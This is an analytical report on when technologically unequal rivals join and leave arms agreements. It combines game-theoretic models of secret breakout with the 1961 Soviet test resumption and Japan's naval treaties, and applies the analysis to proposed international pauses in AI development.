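# Strategic timing of entry and exit in agreements between technologically unequal rivals

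## What does it mean to time entry into and exit from an agreement?

At 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August 1961, the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the Soviet Union was resuming nuclear tests. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had all refrained from testing since 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. American intelligence had advance warning, and the White House responded publicly about two hours later, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on that evening. The White House (1961) accused the Soviet government of abandoning serious negotiations "in order to free its hand" and recalled the American ambassador.

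Rivals who compete in a dangerous technology sometimes agree to stop or limit its development, and each chooses when to join and when to leave. The timing matters because the rivals continue to compete while the agreement lasts. One side may rest while the other learns, builds or prepares, so a state can be better placed when it leaves than when it joined. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that states often use arms control to pursue competitive aims, and that the purpose of a single agreement may change over time.

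In this report, the *leader* is the rival that is ahead in the technology being limited, and the *laggard* is the rival that is behind. A *moratorium* is an agreed or parallel halt to an activity, with or without a treaty; in AI it is usually called a "pause". For example, the 1958 halt in nuclear testing had no treaty. In August 1959 the Soviet government declared that it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did, as the N.Z. Press Association reported in *ATOM TESTS*.

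Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, defines exit as a state's unilateral withdrawal from an agreement it has ratified, which ends both its obligations and its status as a party. This legal definition is too narrow for strategic purposes, since a state can also secretly stop complying. Here, a *declared exit* means leaving openly, by withdrawing under the agreement's terms, letting it expire or announcing, as TASS did, that the forbidden activity will resume. A *secret breakout* means covertly doing the forbidden work while formally remaining a member. Either is an *opportunistic exit* if the state does it because membership has improved its position for the race that follows. Helfer uses "opportunistic" more loosely, for states that quit whenever compliance becomes burdensome or inconvenient. The narrower sense is harder to prove because it depends on the state's motive,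 and a state that has used a treaty to catch up will usually give another reason for leaving.

### From negotiation to response

An agreement passes through negotiation, signature, compliance, notice or secret preparation, exit, and response, and at nearly every stage someone can choose when to act.

Timing an agreement starts with deciding whether to delay it. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models cooperation between states as two linked phases. The states first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, then must enforce the one they chose. While bargaining, either side can hold out for better terms. Delay rarely hurts both sides equally, because the technology keeps advancing until they sign.

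Signing an agreement fixes its terms, and the parties then begin to comply. A state that intends to leave can give notice or prepare in secret. Helfer reports that treaties allowing withdrawal most often require six or twelve months' notice. This *notice period* is the time between a state's announcement that it will withdraw and its release from the treaty's limits. The large majority of these treaties do not require the departing state to justify its exit. In a random sample of 142 treaties that Helfer cites, 60 per cent had a withdrawal clause, but fewer than half of the security agreements did.

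Secret preparation to leave an agreement gives the other side no warning and may not break the agreement's rules. The Soviet pledge of 1959 covered nuclear explosions but not preparations for them. The Soviet Union set off an estimated 50 devices in the test series that began in September 1961. The historical essay *Approaches toward world peace* infers from the speed of the series that the Soviets had planned it for many months, while their diplomats were still negotiating.

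A state must also choose when to exit. Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, treats the ability to surprise an opponent as a resource that a state can use now or save for a more important occasion. Axelrod (2014) later adapted the model to cyber attack and compared the choice to using a double agent, where waiting for a big event may be worthwhile but waiting too long may allow the enemy to discover the agent. A state planning a secret breakout faces the same choice, since its gain may grow with time but so does the chance of discovery. A state that declares its exit must also consider who will be blamed. American intelligence judged in *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961) that Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume nuclear testing first, which would have freed them to test while Washington took the blame.

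Whether a party gains from exit depends on the response. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will probably not deter a violator unless the violator also fears that the consequences will outweigh the gains. Ikle listed as possible consequences the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement, and measures that go further. In a technological race, the restoring measures matter most, and they take time.

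Two delays use up that time. The *detection delay* runs from the start of the forbidden work to its discovery, and the *restart delay* is the time a halted programme needs to return to full speed. Suppose a laggard needs twelve months of secret work to draw level, and the leader discovers the work after seven. A leader that can restart in three months will still be ahead when it reaches full speed, but if it needs six months, the laggard will already have drawn level. The *response window* is the time in which the leader can still respond to a breakout before it succeeds. With a restart delay of three months, it closes nine months after the secret work begins.

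### How far ahead is the leader?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), which models a pause in AI development, separates several quantities that people often conflate when they speak of a "six-month lead". The *capability gap* is the distance between the two rivals, conveniently measured in months of the leader's normal progress. The *calendar lag* is the time since the leader was where the laggard is now. The *catch-up time* is how long the laggard would need to reach the leader if the leader stood still. A laggard may therefore need twelve months to catch up without being twelve months behind by either of the other measures.

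In Gan's example, the laggard starts six months behind but would need twelve months to catch up if the leader halted. The difference comes from *diffusion*, the part of the laggard's progress that comes from the leader's knowledge through publication, copying or espionage. Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the laggard's speed at first. Once the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so the laggard closes the last part of the gap mostly through its own, slower research. Gan took the six and twelve months from a published scenario and derived the 81 per cent from them, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not measure any real country.

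If both sides pause and keep their word, the capability gap stays at six months of progress. The calendar lag by definition grows by a month every month, reaching 18 months after one year and 30 after two. The catch-up time shrinks from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two, because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme would cover the same distance faster. A leader that watched only the calendar lag would feel safer each month, even though its real margin, the catch-up time, would halve over the two years.

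### Why sign, and why leave?

The usual starting point for the incentives is the prisoner's dilemma. In the story that gave the game its name, a prosecutor questions two accomplices separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Gan gives the choice between pausing and advancing the same structure, with these illustrative payoffs (the leader's first, the laggard's second):

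| | Laggard pauses | Laggard advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If the laggard pauses, the leader gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the laggard advances, the leader gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. The leader therefore does better by advancing in either case, and the same is true for the laggard. So both advance and get 1.0 each, although they would get 2.5 each if both paused. In Gan's model, both sides gain from mutual restraint because it lowers the risk of catastrophe and saves money on development.

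The payoffs here are equal, which is a simplification for unequal rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that the dilemma requires only that each side rank its own four outcomes in this order. A leader that preferred an open race to a mutual pause would be in a different game and would have no reason to sign.

Repetition can rescue cooperation. Suppose the same two rivals face this table again and again, each pauses until the other advances, and after that it advances for good. Let *p* be the probability that there will be another round. Pausing throughout is worth 2.5/(1 − *p*). Advancing now brings 3.2 once and 1.0 in each later round, or 3.2 + *p*/(1 − *p*) in all. Pausing is at least as good when

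*p* ≥ (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 0.32.

With these numbers a one-in-three chance of meeting again is enough. Game theorists call this prospect of future rounds the "shadow of the future".

The threat of retaliation can fail if both sides know which round is the last. Neither has any reason to pause in that round, so retaliation has no force in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A fixed expiry date can mark such a last round, and so can a finish line in the technology. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who play long games of known length behave much as they do in open-ended ones until the last few rounds, which suggests that the danger of a side ending its pause is greatest near the end.

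A more serious difficulty arises when a single round may decide the contest. Give a side that advances alone a probability *q* of winning so completely that it keeps its 3.2 in every later round and need not fear retaliation. The condition for pausing becomes

*p*(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.32.

If *q* is one half, the chance of another round must be at least 0.64. If *q* is above about 0.68, both sides will advance even if they are certain to meet again. This is one form of the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it once its position has changed.

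Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* that states are more likely to cooperate when they would lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting others. A decisive technology raises both the potential loss and the potential gain. Fearon shows that states expecting a deal to last have more reason to bargain hard over its terms, so a long future can delay an agreement even though it makes the agreement easier to keep.

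### Ahead in what?

States can be unequal in knowledge, in industrial capacity and in readiness to resume, and the historical cases mix all of these.

Knowledge is what each side has learned how to make. After the tests of 1961, the Soviet delegate Semyon Tsarapkin cited a gap in knowledge, maintaining that the Soviet Union had resumed testing because the United States was ahead in weapons development, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Industrial capacity is what each side could build, and how quickly, if the limits went away. Maurer notes that calculations of relative industrial as well as military advantage shaped the naval treaties between the world wars, in which the United States and Britain imposed a ratio of ten to six on Japan.

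In Gan's model, how far a laggard is behind can differ from how long it needs to catch up with a halted leader. A laggard that is six months behind and has less computing power than the leader needs 12 months to catch up, while one that is equally far behind but has the leader's computing power needs only 4.4 months.

Readiness is how quickly a side can resume testing. On 5 September, six days after the TASS broadcast, Kennedy ordered underground tests to resume (Kennedy, 1961, *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*). American tests in the atmosphere, where the Soviet Union was already testing, did not resume until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the broadcast. Part of that delay was political, since Kennedy's advisers disagreed about whether to test in the atmosphere at all, and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, hesitated to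 let the Americans use Christmas Island. By Tsarapkin's account the Soviet Union was behind in weapons knowledge, yet it was readier to test than the United States.

A moratorium on tests slows the growth of knowledge, but each side can still build factories and decide how many scientists and engineers to keep on standby. A leader that lets its test teams disperse while the laggard keeps its own together may therefore lose ground, even though neither side has broken a rule.

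Proposals to pause the development of advanced AI have made these questions of timing more urgent. The standard objection is that a government which restrains its own companies may lose its lead to a foreign programme, and the obvious answer is an agreement that binds both sides. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, has proposed one called Plan A. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 once AI systems match top human experts, and restart in 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres in the meantime. The plan faces many of the difficulties described above: the lead may amount to months, diffusion is heavy, computing power could grow throughout the pause, the prize might be decisive, and both sides would know the restart date in advance. The five-year pause is also longer than the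 one year in which the laggard in Gan's example could catch a halted leader.

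## When does joining and then leaving pay the side that is behind?

When rivals advance equally fast, the laggard never gets closer to the leader. An agreement can narrow the gap if it slows the leader more than the laggard. Whether the laggard should then leave depends on how much it has caught up and how quickly the leader could respond. A small model with illustrative numbers makes these conditions exact.

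### How membership changes the race

Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead and both sides make one month of progress per month. Without an agreement, the gap stays at 12 months.

The two sides now agree on a *cap* at the level the leader has already reached. The leader must halt. The laggard may keep working below the cap, but the restrictions slow it to half speed, so the gap shrinks by half a month every month. After *t* months the gap is 12 − *t*/2 months. It is six months at month 12 and zero at month 24, when the laggard reaches the cap.

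Suppose the laggard is six months behind, leaves at month 12 and returns to full speed. The leader takes three months to detect a secret breakout and four months to restart. If the laggard breaks out secretly, it works alone for seven months and ends one month ahead. If it declares its exit and resumes work the same day, the leader loses only four months and stays two months ahead. If the agreement requires six months' notice, the laggard has to announce its exit at month 6 to be free at month 12. The leader prepares during the notice period, so both sides resume on the same day and the leader is still six months ahead.

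Under a *freeze*, both sides stop where they are, so the gap at month 12 is still 12 months. If the side that is behind then secretly breaks out and works alone for the same seven months, the leader remains five months ahead.

| How the laggard leaves at month 12 | Gap at that point (months) | Months it works alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret breakout from the cap | 6 | 7 | Laggard 1 month ahead |
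| Declared exit, no notice | 6 | 4 | Leader 2 months ahead |
| Declared exit after six months' notice | 6 | 0 | Leader 6 months ahead |
| Secret breakout from a freeze | 12 | 7 | Leader 5 months ahead |

A secret breakout puts the laggard ahead whenever the gap is shorter than the detection delay plus the restart delay. Under the cap, this is true after month 10, when the gap falls below seven months. From then on, the leader would discover the work too late to restart before being overtaken.

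*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, finds a similar threshold in a model of two firms that see each other's research after a one-period delay. In each period a firm can advance one step, or two steps at a higher cost. A firm that is two steps behind drops out, because even an unseen two-step advance would not bring it level. A firm that is one step behind may catch up before the leader can react, so the leader cannot safely keep advancing one step at a time. As the delay shrinks to zero, the follower always drops out. The cap moves a laggard from a gap it cannot close to one it can, since seven unobserved or unanswered months are too few to close a gap of 12 but enough to close a gap of six.

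### What is a breakout worth?

Suppose the technology is worth 100 to the side that wins the race, and that a catastrophe, such as an accident or a war, would leave both sides with nothing. The chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent in an open race and 5 per cent if both sides comply. It is 20 per cent after a breakout, assuming one side working mostly alone takes fewer risks than two sides racing openly.

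If both sides comply, they share the prize 65 to 35 in the leader's favour. Otherwise, each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning if they are level. Each month of lead or lag shifts this by five points, but neither side's chance falls below 10 per cent. A laggard 12 months behind therefore has a 10 per cent chance of winning an open race. Its chance is 55 per cent after a breakout from the cap and 25 per cent after a breakout from a freeze.

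Each side's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by its expected share of the prize. The laggard's payoff is 0.60 × 10 = 6 in an open race, 0.95 × 35 = 33.25 if it complies, and 0.80 × 55 = 44 if it breaks out of the cap.

| Outcome | Chance of catastrophe | Laggard's chance or share | Laggard's payoff | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open race | 40% | 10% | 6 | 54 |
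| Both comply | 5% | 35% | 33.25 | 61.75 |
| Secret breakout from the cap | 20% | 55% | 44 | 36 |
| Secret breakout from a freeze | 20% | 25% | 20 | 60 |

Breaking out of the cap at month 12 brings the laggard 10.75 more than staying, so it is the better choice unless other losses, such as sanctions or lost trade, exceed that gain. Under a freeze, a breakout is worth only 20, so the laggard does better to stay.

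A breakout can benefit the laggard even if it stays behind the leader. The laggard needs a chance of winning above 41.6 per cent (33.25 divided by 0.80), which it has if it ends up less than about 1.7 months behind. Under the cap, a breakout therefore benefits the laggard from month 7, although a breakout before month 10 would not let it catch up.

The laggard does worse by leaving openly at month 12 than by staying. A declared exit starts an open race, with its 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. That race is worth 0.60 × 40 = 24 to the laggard from two months behind, and 12 from six months behind, after a notice period. The case for a breakout also depends heavily on the laggard's belief that it is safer than a race. If the laggard thought the two equally dangerous, the breakout would be worth 33, very slightly less than staying.

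A few months of secret work matter this much only because they create a lasting lead. Fearon's model of bargaining and enforcement shows how little they matter otherwise. There, a state that cheats enjoys an extra benefit until the other side notices, and after that neither side ever cooperates again. Let compliance bring the state *z* a year, undetected cheating *a*, and the breakdown of cooperation a yearly loss of *c*, and let the state discount the future at a yearly rate *r*. It complies if

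*r* × (detection delay) ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)].

With *z* = 0.35, *a* = 1.2, *c* = 0.5 and *r* = 10 per cent, the right-hand side is about 0.69, so the state would comply even if detection took almost seven years. A state with the better share, *z* = 0.65, would comply even if detection took up to 11 years. Fearon concludes that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, because the side with the worse terms is more tempted to renege. A laggard usually has the worse terms, and in a technological race it also keeps the head start it gained by cheating, even after the leader catches it.

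Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, take such a lasting gain into account. In their model, a state that arms secretly succeeds in each period with probability λ. If it fails, the other side detects the attempt with probability τ. Leaving aside the cost of the arms programme, the state complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G*,

where *S* is the surplus that the deal creates and *G* is what success would add to the cheater's position. Suppose a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of success each month and success is worth four times the surplus. The chance of detection must then be at least one in three each month, which means an average detection delay of no more than three months. If success is worth five times the surplus, the chance must be at least 44 per cent.

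Closer inspection would shorten the delay, but Coe and Vaynman argue that it can expose a state's weaknesses to its rival. They contend that after the Gulf War, Iraq had nothing to hide but obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. A state that is behind and intends to comply may therefore refuse the inspections that would prove its compliance.

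### Why the leader may refuse to sign

The leader can do the same arithmetic. It expects 54 from racing, 61.75 from an agreement that lasts, and 36 if the laggard breaks out at month 12. If *b* is the chance of a breakout, signing the cap is better than racing when

61.75(1 − *b*) + 36*b* ≥ 54,

which holds if *b* is below about 30 per cent.

A leader that knows the laggard's payoffs will put the chance of a breakout much higher than that, since breaking out is the laggard's better choice. The leader will refuse to sign, the two will race, and the laggard will end with 6. If the laggard had been able to commit to staying, it would have had 33.25. Because the leader anticipates a breakout, having that option lowers the laggard's payoff by 27.25 instead of raising it by 10.75.

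Offering the laggard a larger share does not solve the problem. The share would have to be worth 44 to match the payoff from breaking out. Two compliant rivals have only 95 to divide, so the leader would keep 51, which is less than the 54 it expects from racing.

This is an instance of a general result in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Two sides divide a stream of benefits, and neither can commit to a future division. Either can use force to secure a share for good, but doing so destroys part of the benefits. A side that is weak now but will be strong later must promise its opponent enough to prevent an attack while the opponent still has the advantage. Once the weak side is strong, however, it will want to take back what it promised. Powell shows that bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has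 received as much as it could secure alone.

In the example, the laggard can secure 6 by racing today and 44 by breaking out at month 12, a shift of 38. This is more than the surplus of 95 − 54 − 6 = 35, so no agreement on the cap can hold. Under a freeze, the shift is only 20 − 6 = 14, and any share for the laggard between about 21 and 43 per cent of the prize would keep both sides in the agreement. Powell writes about war, where the side that expects to decline can attack. In a technological rivalry, that side can instead refuse the agreement and race.

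Repeated dealings do not solve the problem if one breakout could decide the race. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates this with two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

Fearon thinks wars of this kind, in which each side hurries to strike first, are less common than preventive wars, in which a declining state attacks a rising one. The declining state may not expect its rival ever to attack, but it fears the peace it would have to accept once the rival had grown stronger. The side that is ahead has the same worry when it considers a cap, since it may one day have to bargain with an equal over matters it can now decide alone.

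In Fearon's model, a rising state can benefit from giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, because its rival then has less reason to attack. A freeze limits the laggard in this way. The laggard gives up six months of lawful progress in the first year, and in return the leader is willing to sign an agreement. The leader does not have to trust the laggard, because it expects 60 even if the laggard breaks out of the freeze, compared with 54 from racing. A laggard that wants an agreement can therefore gain by asking for tighter limits on itself.

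The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Powell discusses another model of Fearon's, in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly, because the weaker side can concede gradually. War becomes possible when a small concession, such as a mountain pass, causes a sudden jump in strength, though Powell finds that the jump has to be fairly large. The laggard's lawful progress under the cap is gradual, and the parties could adjust their shares as the gap closes. But the leader faces the seven months gained in a secret breakout all at once, when there is nothing left to renegotiate.

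The leader may also misjudge how fast the laggard will catch up. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model a weapon that may spread at an uncertain time to the side that lacks it. They find that preventive war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and durable. Because states act on their expectations, a state may do nothing about a large shift that it believes is distant. Bas and Coe suggest that this partly explains why President Truman did not use force to protect the American nuclear monopoly. The United States knew that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb but expected it to take much longer than it did. A leader that made the same mistake when considering a cap would sign an agreement that it should refuse.

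Fearon's model of bargaining and enforcement implies that states have no reason to negotiate seriously if they expect no deal to be enforceable. The treaties that rivals signed are therefore mostly ones they expected to hold. Probably few were as easy to exploit as this cap, which limits what we can learn from history about such treaties.

### When is the best time to leave?

Suppose the leader has signed the cap anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the laggard. A secret breakout after *t* months puts the laggard *t*/2 − 5 months ahead and is worth 20 + 2*t* under the rules above, so its value rises from 44 at month 12 to 68 at month 24. If nothing could go wrong, the laggard would wait until the gap had closed.

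After month 24, the laggard can make no further gains by lawful means. Waiting longer helps it only if the leader's restart delay is growing, for example because the leader's specialists are taking other jobs. If the delay grew by a week for every month after month 24, a breakout at month 28 would leave the laggard about eight months ahead instead of seven.

But if the laggard waits, the leader may discover its preparations or leave first. At month 12, either event would put the laggard in an open race from six months behind, which is worth only 12. Waiting one more month would raise the value of its breakout from 44 to 46, so waiting is worthwhile if the chance of either event is below 2/(46 − 12), or about 6 per cent a month. By month 20 the laggard has more to lose, and the tolerable risk has fallen to about 5.3 per cent.

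Small differences in the monthly risk therefore shift the best exit date by many months. At a steady risk just under 5 per cent a month, the laggard should wait until month 24, even though the chance of something going wrong between months 12 and 24 is about 46 per cent. At 5.5 per cent it should leave around month 17, and at 6 per cent around month 11. A real government could hardly estimate the monthly risk to within one percentage point, so the model cannot predict an exit date with any precision.

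The laggard also has less need for secrecy if it waits longer to leave. If the agreement requires no notice, a declared exit benefits the laggard from month 19, when the gap is small enough that the four months the leader needs to restart outweigh the extra danger of an open race. If the agreement requires enough notice for the leader to prepare, a declared exit never benefits the laggard in this example. Even at month 24, it would only start the race level with the leader, which is worth 30 to it, compared with 33.25 for complying.

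A leader that foresees a breakout will leave first if it can quietly prepare its restart. If it expects a breakout at month 24, it does better to leave at month 23. The laggard, expecting that, does better to break out at month 22, and so on back to about month 3, when a breakout would leave the leader with 54, the same as it expects from a race. An agreement that could have lasted indefinitely then breaks down within a few months, and the leader gains nothing from having signed. Under a freeze this process never starts, because a breakout is always worth less to the laggard than staying.

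This backward pull also appears in the economics of new technology, where firms choose when to adopt an invention. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, show that when two firms compete, the threat that one will move first eliminates the advantage of being first. They also find that if the gain from moving first is small enough, both firms may wait until the date that suits them jointly. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, find that the gains disappear completely when the rivals are symmetric and the winner takes everything. An agreement is thus most likely to unravel when the rivals are nearly equal and the prize is indivisible. The cap leads to this situation after two years.

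Real rivals do not know each other's plans this well, so the collapse may come late and by accident. Bas and Coe have also modelled a state that watches another's nuclear programme through imperfect intelligence and attacks only once success seems imminent. Depending on chance, it may act in time, act too late or attack a programme that was not close to success. A leader under a cap faces a similar choice, since it benefits from each month of compliance as long as the laggard does not break out.

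The laggard may also leave earlier than the size of the gap would suggest if it expects the leader's response to become stronger. Spaniel (2019), in *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, calls the time before a rival's threat becomes credible a "window of opportunity". If the rival cannot credibly threaten preventive war today but will be able to later, a state considering new weapons must build them now or lose the concessions they would bring. Spaniel applies this to the Soviet bomb of 1949. After the Second World War the United States was too exhausted to threaten war credibly, but Moscow worried that this would change. If the threat is credible from the start, the rising state does not build, as Spaniel shows in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*. Under the cap, a leader that announces better monitoring or a faster restart but needs a year to put it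 in place may therefore prompt the breakout it wants to prevent.

### Which assumptions drive the result?

The 10.75 advantage of breaking out at month 12 depends on several numbers, which the table changes one at a time while holding the others fixed.

| Assumption | Value in the example | A breakout stops paying if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Gap that the laggard lawfully closes per month | 0.5 months | below about 0.28 |
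| Laggard's speed while it works alone, compared with the leader's normal speed | 100% | below about 62% |
| Detection delay and restart delay together | 7 months | below about 4.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe after a breakout | 20% | above about 39.5% |
| Laggard's share of the prize under compliance | 35% | above about 46% |
| Other costs of breaking out | 0 | above 10.75 |

The laggard's speed is the easiest of these to overestimate, because diffusion fades once the leader halts, as in Gan's example. If the laggard could manage only half the leader's normal pace on its own, seven months of secret work would close the gap by three and a half months, and the leader would still be ahead.

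The leader is willing to sign only because it fears a race. If it put the chance of catastrophe in an open race below about 31 per cent, it would expect to do better by racing than under an agreement that both sides kept, and it would refuse to sign even with a laggard it trusted completely. The example gives both governments the same estimate of the danger, but in practice they may disagree.

In the example, the winner also takes the whole prize. Suppose the winner gets 70 and the loser 30. Racing is then worth only 39.6 to the leader, and a breakout from the cap is worth 41.6 to the laggard. The laggard would still leave if complying gave it 35 per cent, but the leader could now offer it 45 per cent, and both would do better by complying. The commitment problem is therefore much worse when a technology brings permanent dominance than when second place is still worth having.

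Only the laggard can cheat in the example, but a leader could break out too. It would need less time to reach a decisive result because it starts ahead. A laggard that feared this would also have reason to demand quick detection.

Finally, the example counts only the distance between the rivals and ignores how much each already has, which matters for weapons that states accumulate. In *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011), an attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many weapons as the defender. Two equal states build until neither could reach that ratio by adding one more unit while the other stood still. If *m* is 1.5, they stop at three units each, because four against three is not enough to win, while three against two would be. The worse each side is at noticing the other's building, the more weapons both need before they can safely stop. For such weapons, a limit that leaves both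 sides with sizeable arsenals may be harder to exploit than one that leaves them with almost nothing.

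## Did Japan gain by joining the naval treaties and then leaving them?

Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, gave notice in 1934 and was free of its limits at the end of 1936. It lagged behind the United States in shipbuilding capacity, not in knowledge. Its battleship *Nagato*, completed in 1920, was the first with 16-inch guns, but American yards could build far more ships. Japan probably gained by joining, because the treaty allowed it a larger fraction of American strength than it could have maintained in an arms race. Leaving gave it a slightly better ratio to the American fleet for a year or so and then a much worse one.

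### Why Japan signed

After the First World War, Japan and the United States were both planning far larger fleets. Japan's "eight-eight" plan called for eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, all less than eight years old, and the United States wanted a "Navy Second to None" (Costlow 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*). The American programme, which Congress approved in 1916, included ten battleships and six battle cruisers.

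In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the naval powers stop building *capital ships*, meaning battleships and battle cruisers, and scrap many of those they had. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) sets these limits for the three largest navies:

| Tons | United States | Britain | Japan |
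|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, limit | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Capital ships kept in 1922 | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 |
| Aircraft carriers, limit | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan 60 per cent of the American tonnage in capital ships and aircraft carriers. With a few exceptions, no signatory could start a new capital ship for ten years. Cruisers could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than eight inches, but each country could build as many as it liked, and the treaty did not limit the number of destroyers or submarines.

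According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Japanese naval planners wanted at least 70 per cent of American strength because they assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be about 50 per cent stronger than the defender. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be only 1.43 times as strong as the Japanese, but at 60 per cent it would be 1.67 times as strong. The dispute was thus over whether the American fleet would exceed this threshold, which is much like the ratio *m* in Fearon's model of arms races.

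The Americans knew how far Japan would give way. On 28 November the Japanese government cabled its delegation that it could accept 60 per cent if pressed, to avoid a clash with the United States. Herbert Yardley's codebreaking bureau had translated the message by 2 December, and Japan accepted the ratio about a week later, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, considers the bureau's work at the conference of mixed importance, since some translations arrived late and repeated what newspapers had already published. But it credits the decrypts with helping the negotiators hold Japan to its minimum.

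In return, Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of Japan's delegation, asked for and got a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in the Pacific. Under Article 19, the United States could not strengthen its bases in the Philippines, Guam or the Aleutians. Britain accepted the same restriction in Hong Kong, and Japan in Formosa and its smaller island groups, while Hawaii and Singapore were exempt. An American fleet crossing the Pacific would have no strong base near Japan where it could repair and refuel, so a Japanese fleet 60 per cent as large might be enough for defence.

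The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that the minister also saw that mutual limits would reduce the American threat. The size of this benefit depends on whether the United States would otherwise have entered an arms race. President Harding wanted the other powers to think it would, and told Hughes that if they refused, the answer would be "God damn you, it's a race!" But public support for disarmament was strong, Senator William Borah was trying to cut naval spending, and Congress might never have paid for the whole 1916 programme.

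Japan's navy split over the treaty. Katō Kanji, a vice admiral unrelated to the minister, declared that war with America had begun on the day Japan accepted 60 per cent. According to the historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, the minister built up a faction that supported the treaty, while the vice admiral formed one against it. The minister's death in 1923 left the supporters without a strong leader. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, argues that the opposition came mainly from the Naval General Staff, which planned for war, and the support from the leadership of the Navy Ministry.

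### How Japan narrowed the gap

The treaty kept the battleship ratio steady, so the competition moved to other ships, and for most of the 1920s the United States hardly took part. When American admirals asked for large cruisers to make up for the bases they could not build, Congress authorised eight and funded two. President Coolidge did not object, and Dingman suggests he hoped for another conference to limit such ships. One met at Geneva in 1927 and failed. An American admiral had threatened the Japanese beforehand with a race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth", but Congress was not funding such a race.

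The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It allowed Japan 367,050 tons of these, 69.75 per cent of the 526,200 allowed to the United States. Japan got only about 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, which both navies thought essential for a decisive battle. But the Americans agreed not to complete the last of theirs until 1938, so Japan would have 72.2 per cent in 1935, and the ratio would fall from then on. The powers also promised not to start any replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, Article 1).

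Katō Kanji, by then chief of the naval staff, fought the compromise. *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State* relays a Tokyo newspaper report that he objected both to 60 per cent in heavy cruisers and to Japan being unable to build new submarines before 1936. The prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, replied that refusing could set off an arms race that Japan could not win. Hamaguchi prevailed with the emperor's support, but six weeks after the treaty's final approval a gunman shot him, and he later died. Katō Kanji's faction then gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of the navy's influential posts.

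Japan built close to its treaty limits in these years. Its first "replenishment" programme, of March 1931, put 247 million yen into new ships, according to *Imperial Japanese Navy (IJN) Production Plans*. The Taranaki Daily News reported in *Japanese Navy Building* (1933) that in July 1933 the naval staff was determined to build up to the London limits. Japan also rebuilt its old battleships as far as the treaties allowed.

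The naval treaties set a looser cap than the one in the illustrative model, since they allowed the United States to build more than it did. Japan caught up because the United States chose not to build up to its limit, a choice it could reverse.

### Why leave in 1934?

President Roosevelt began to use the US treaty allowance soon after he took office in 1933, starting with an order for nearly a quarter of a billion dollars of naval construction. In March 1934 Congress passed the Vinson–Trammell Act, which authorised more than a hundred ships and a thousand aircraft over eight years, enough to bring the navy up to the treaty limits. Japan was therefore losing its favourable ratio whether it stayed in the treaties or left.

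Article 23 kept the Washington treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936 and required any party that wanted to end it to give two years' notice. To leave as early as possible, Japan had to give notice by the end of 1934. According to The World War II Multimedia Database, the American naval attaché in Tokyo predicted on 7 September that Japan would give notice by then.

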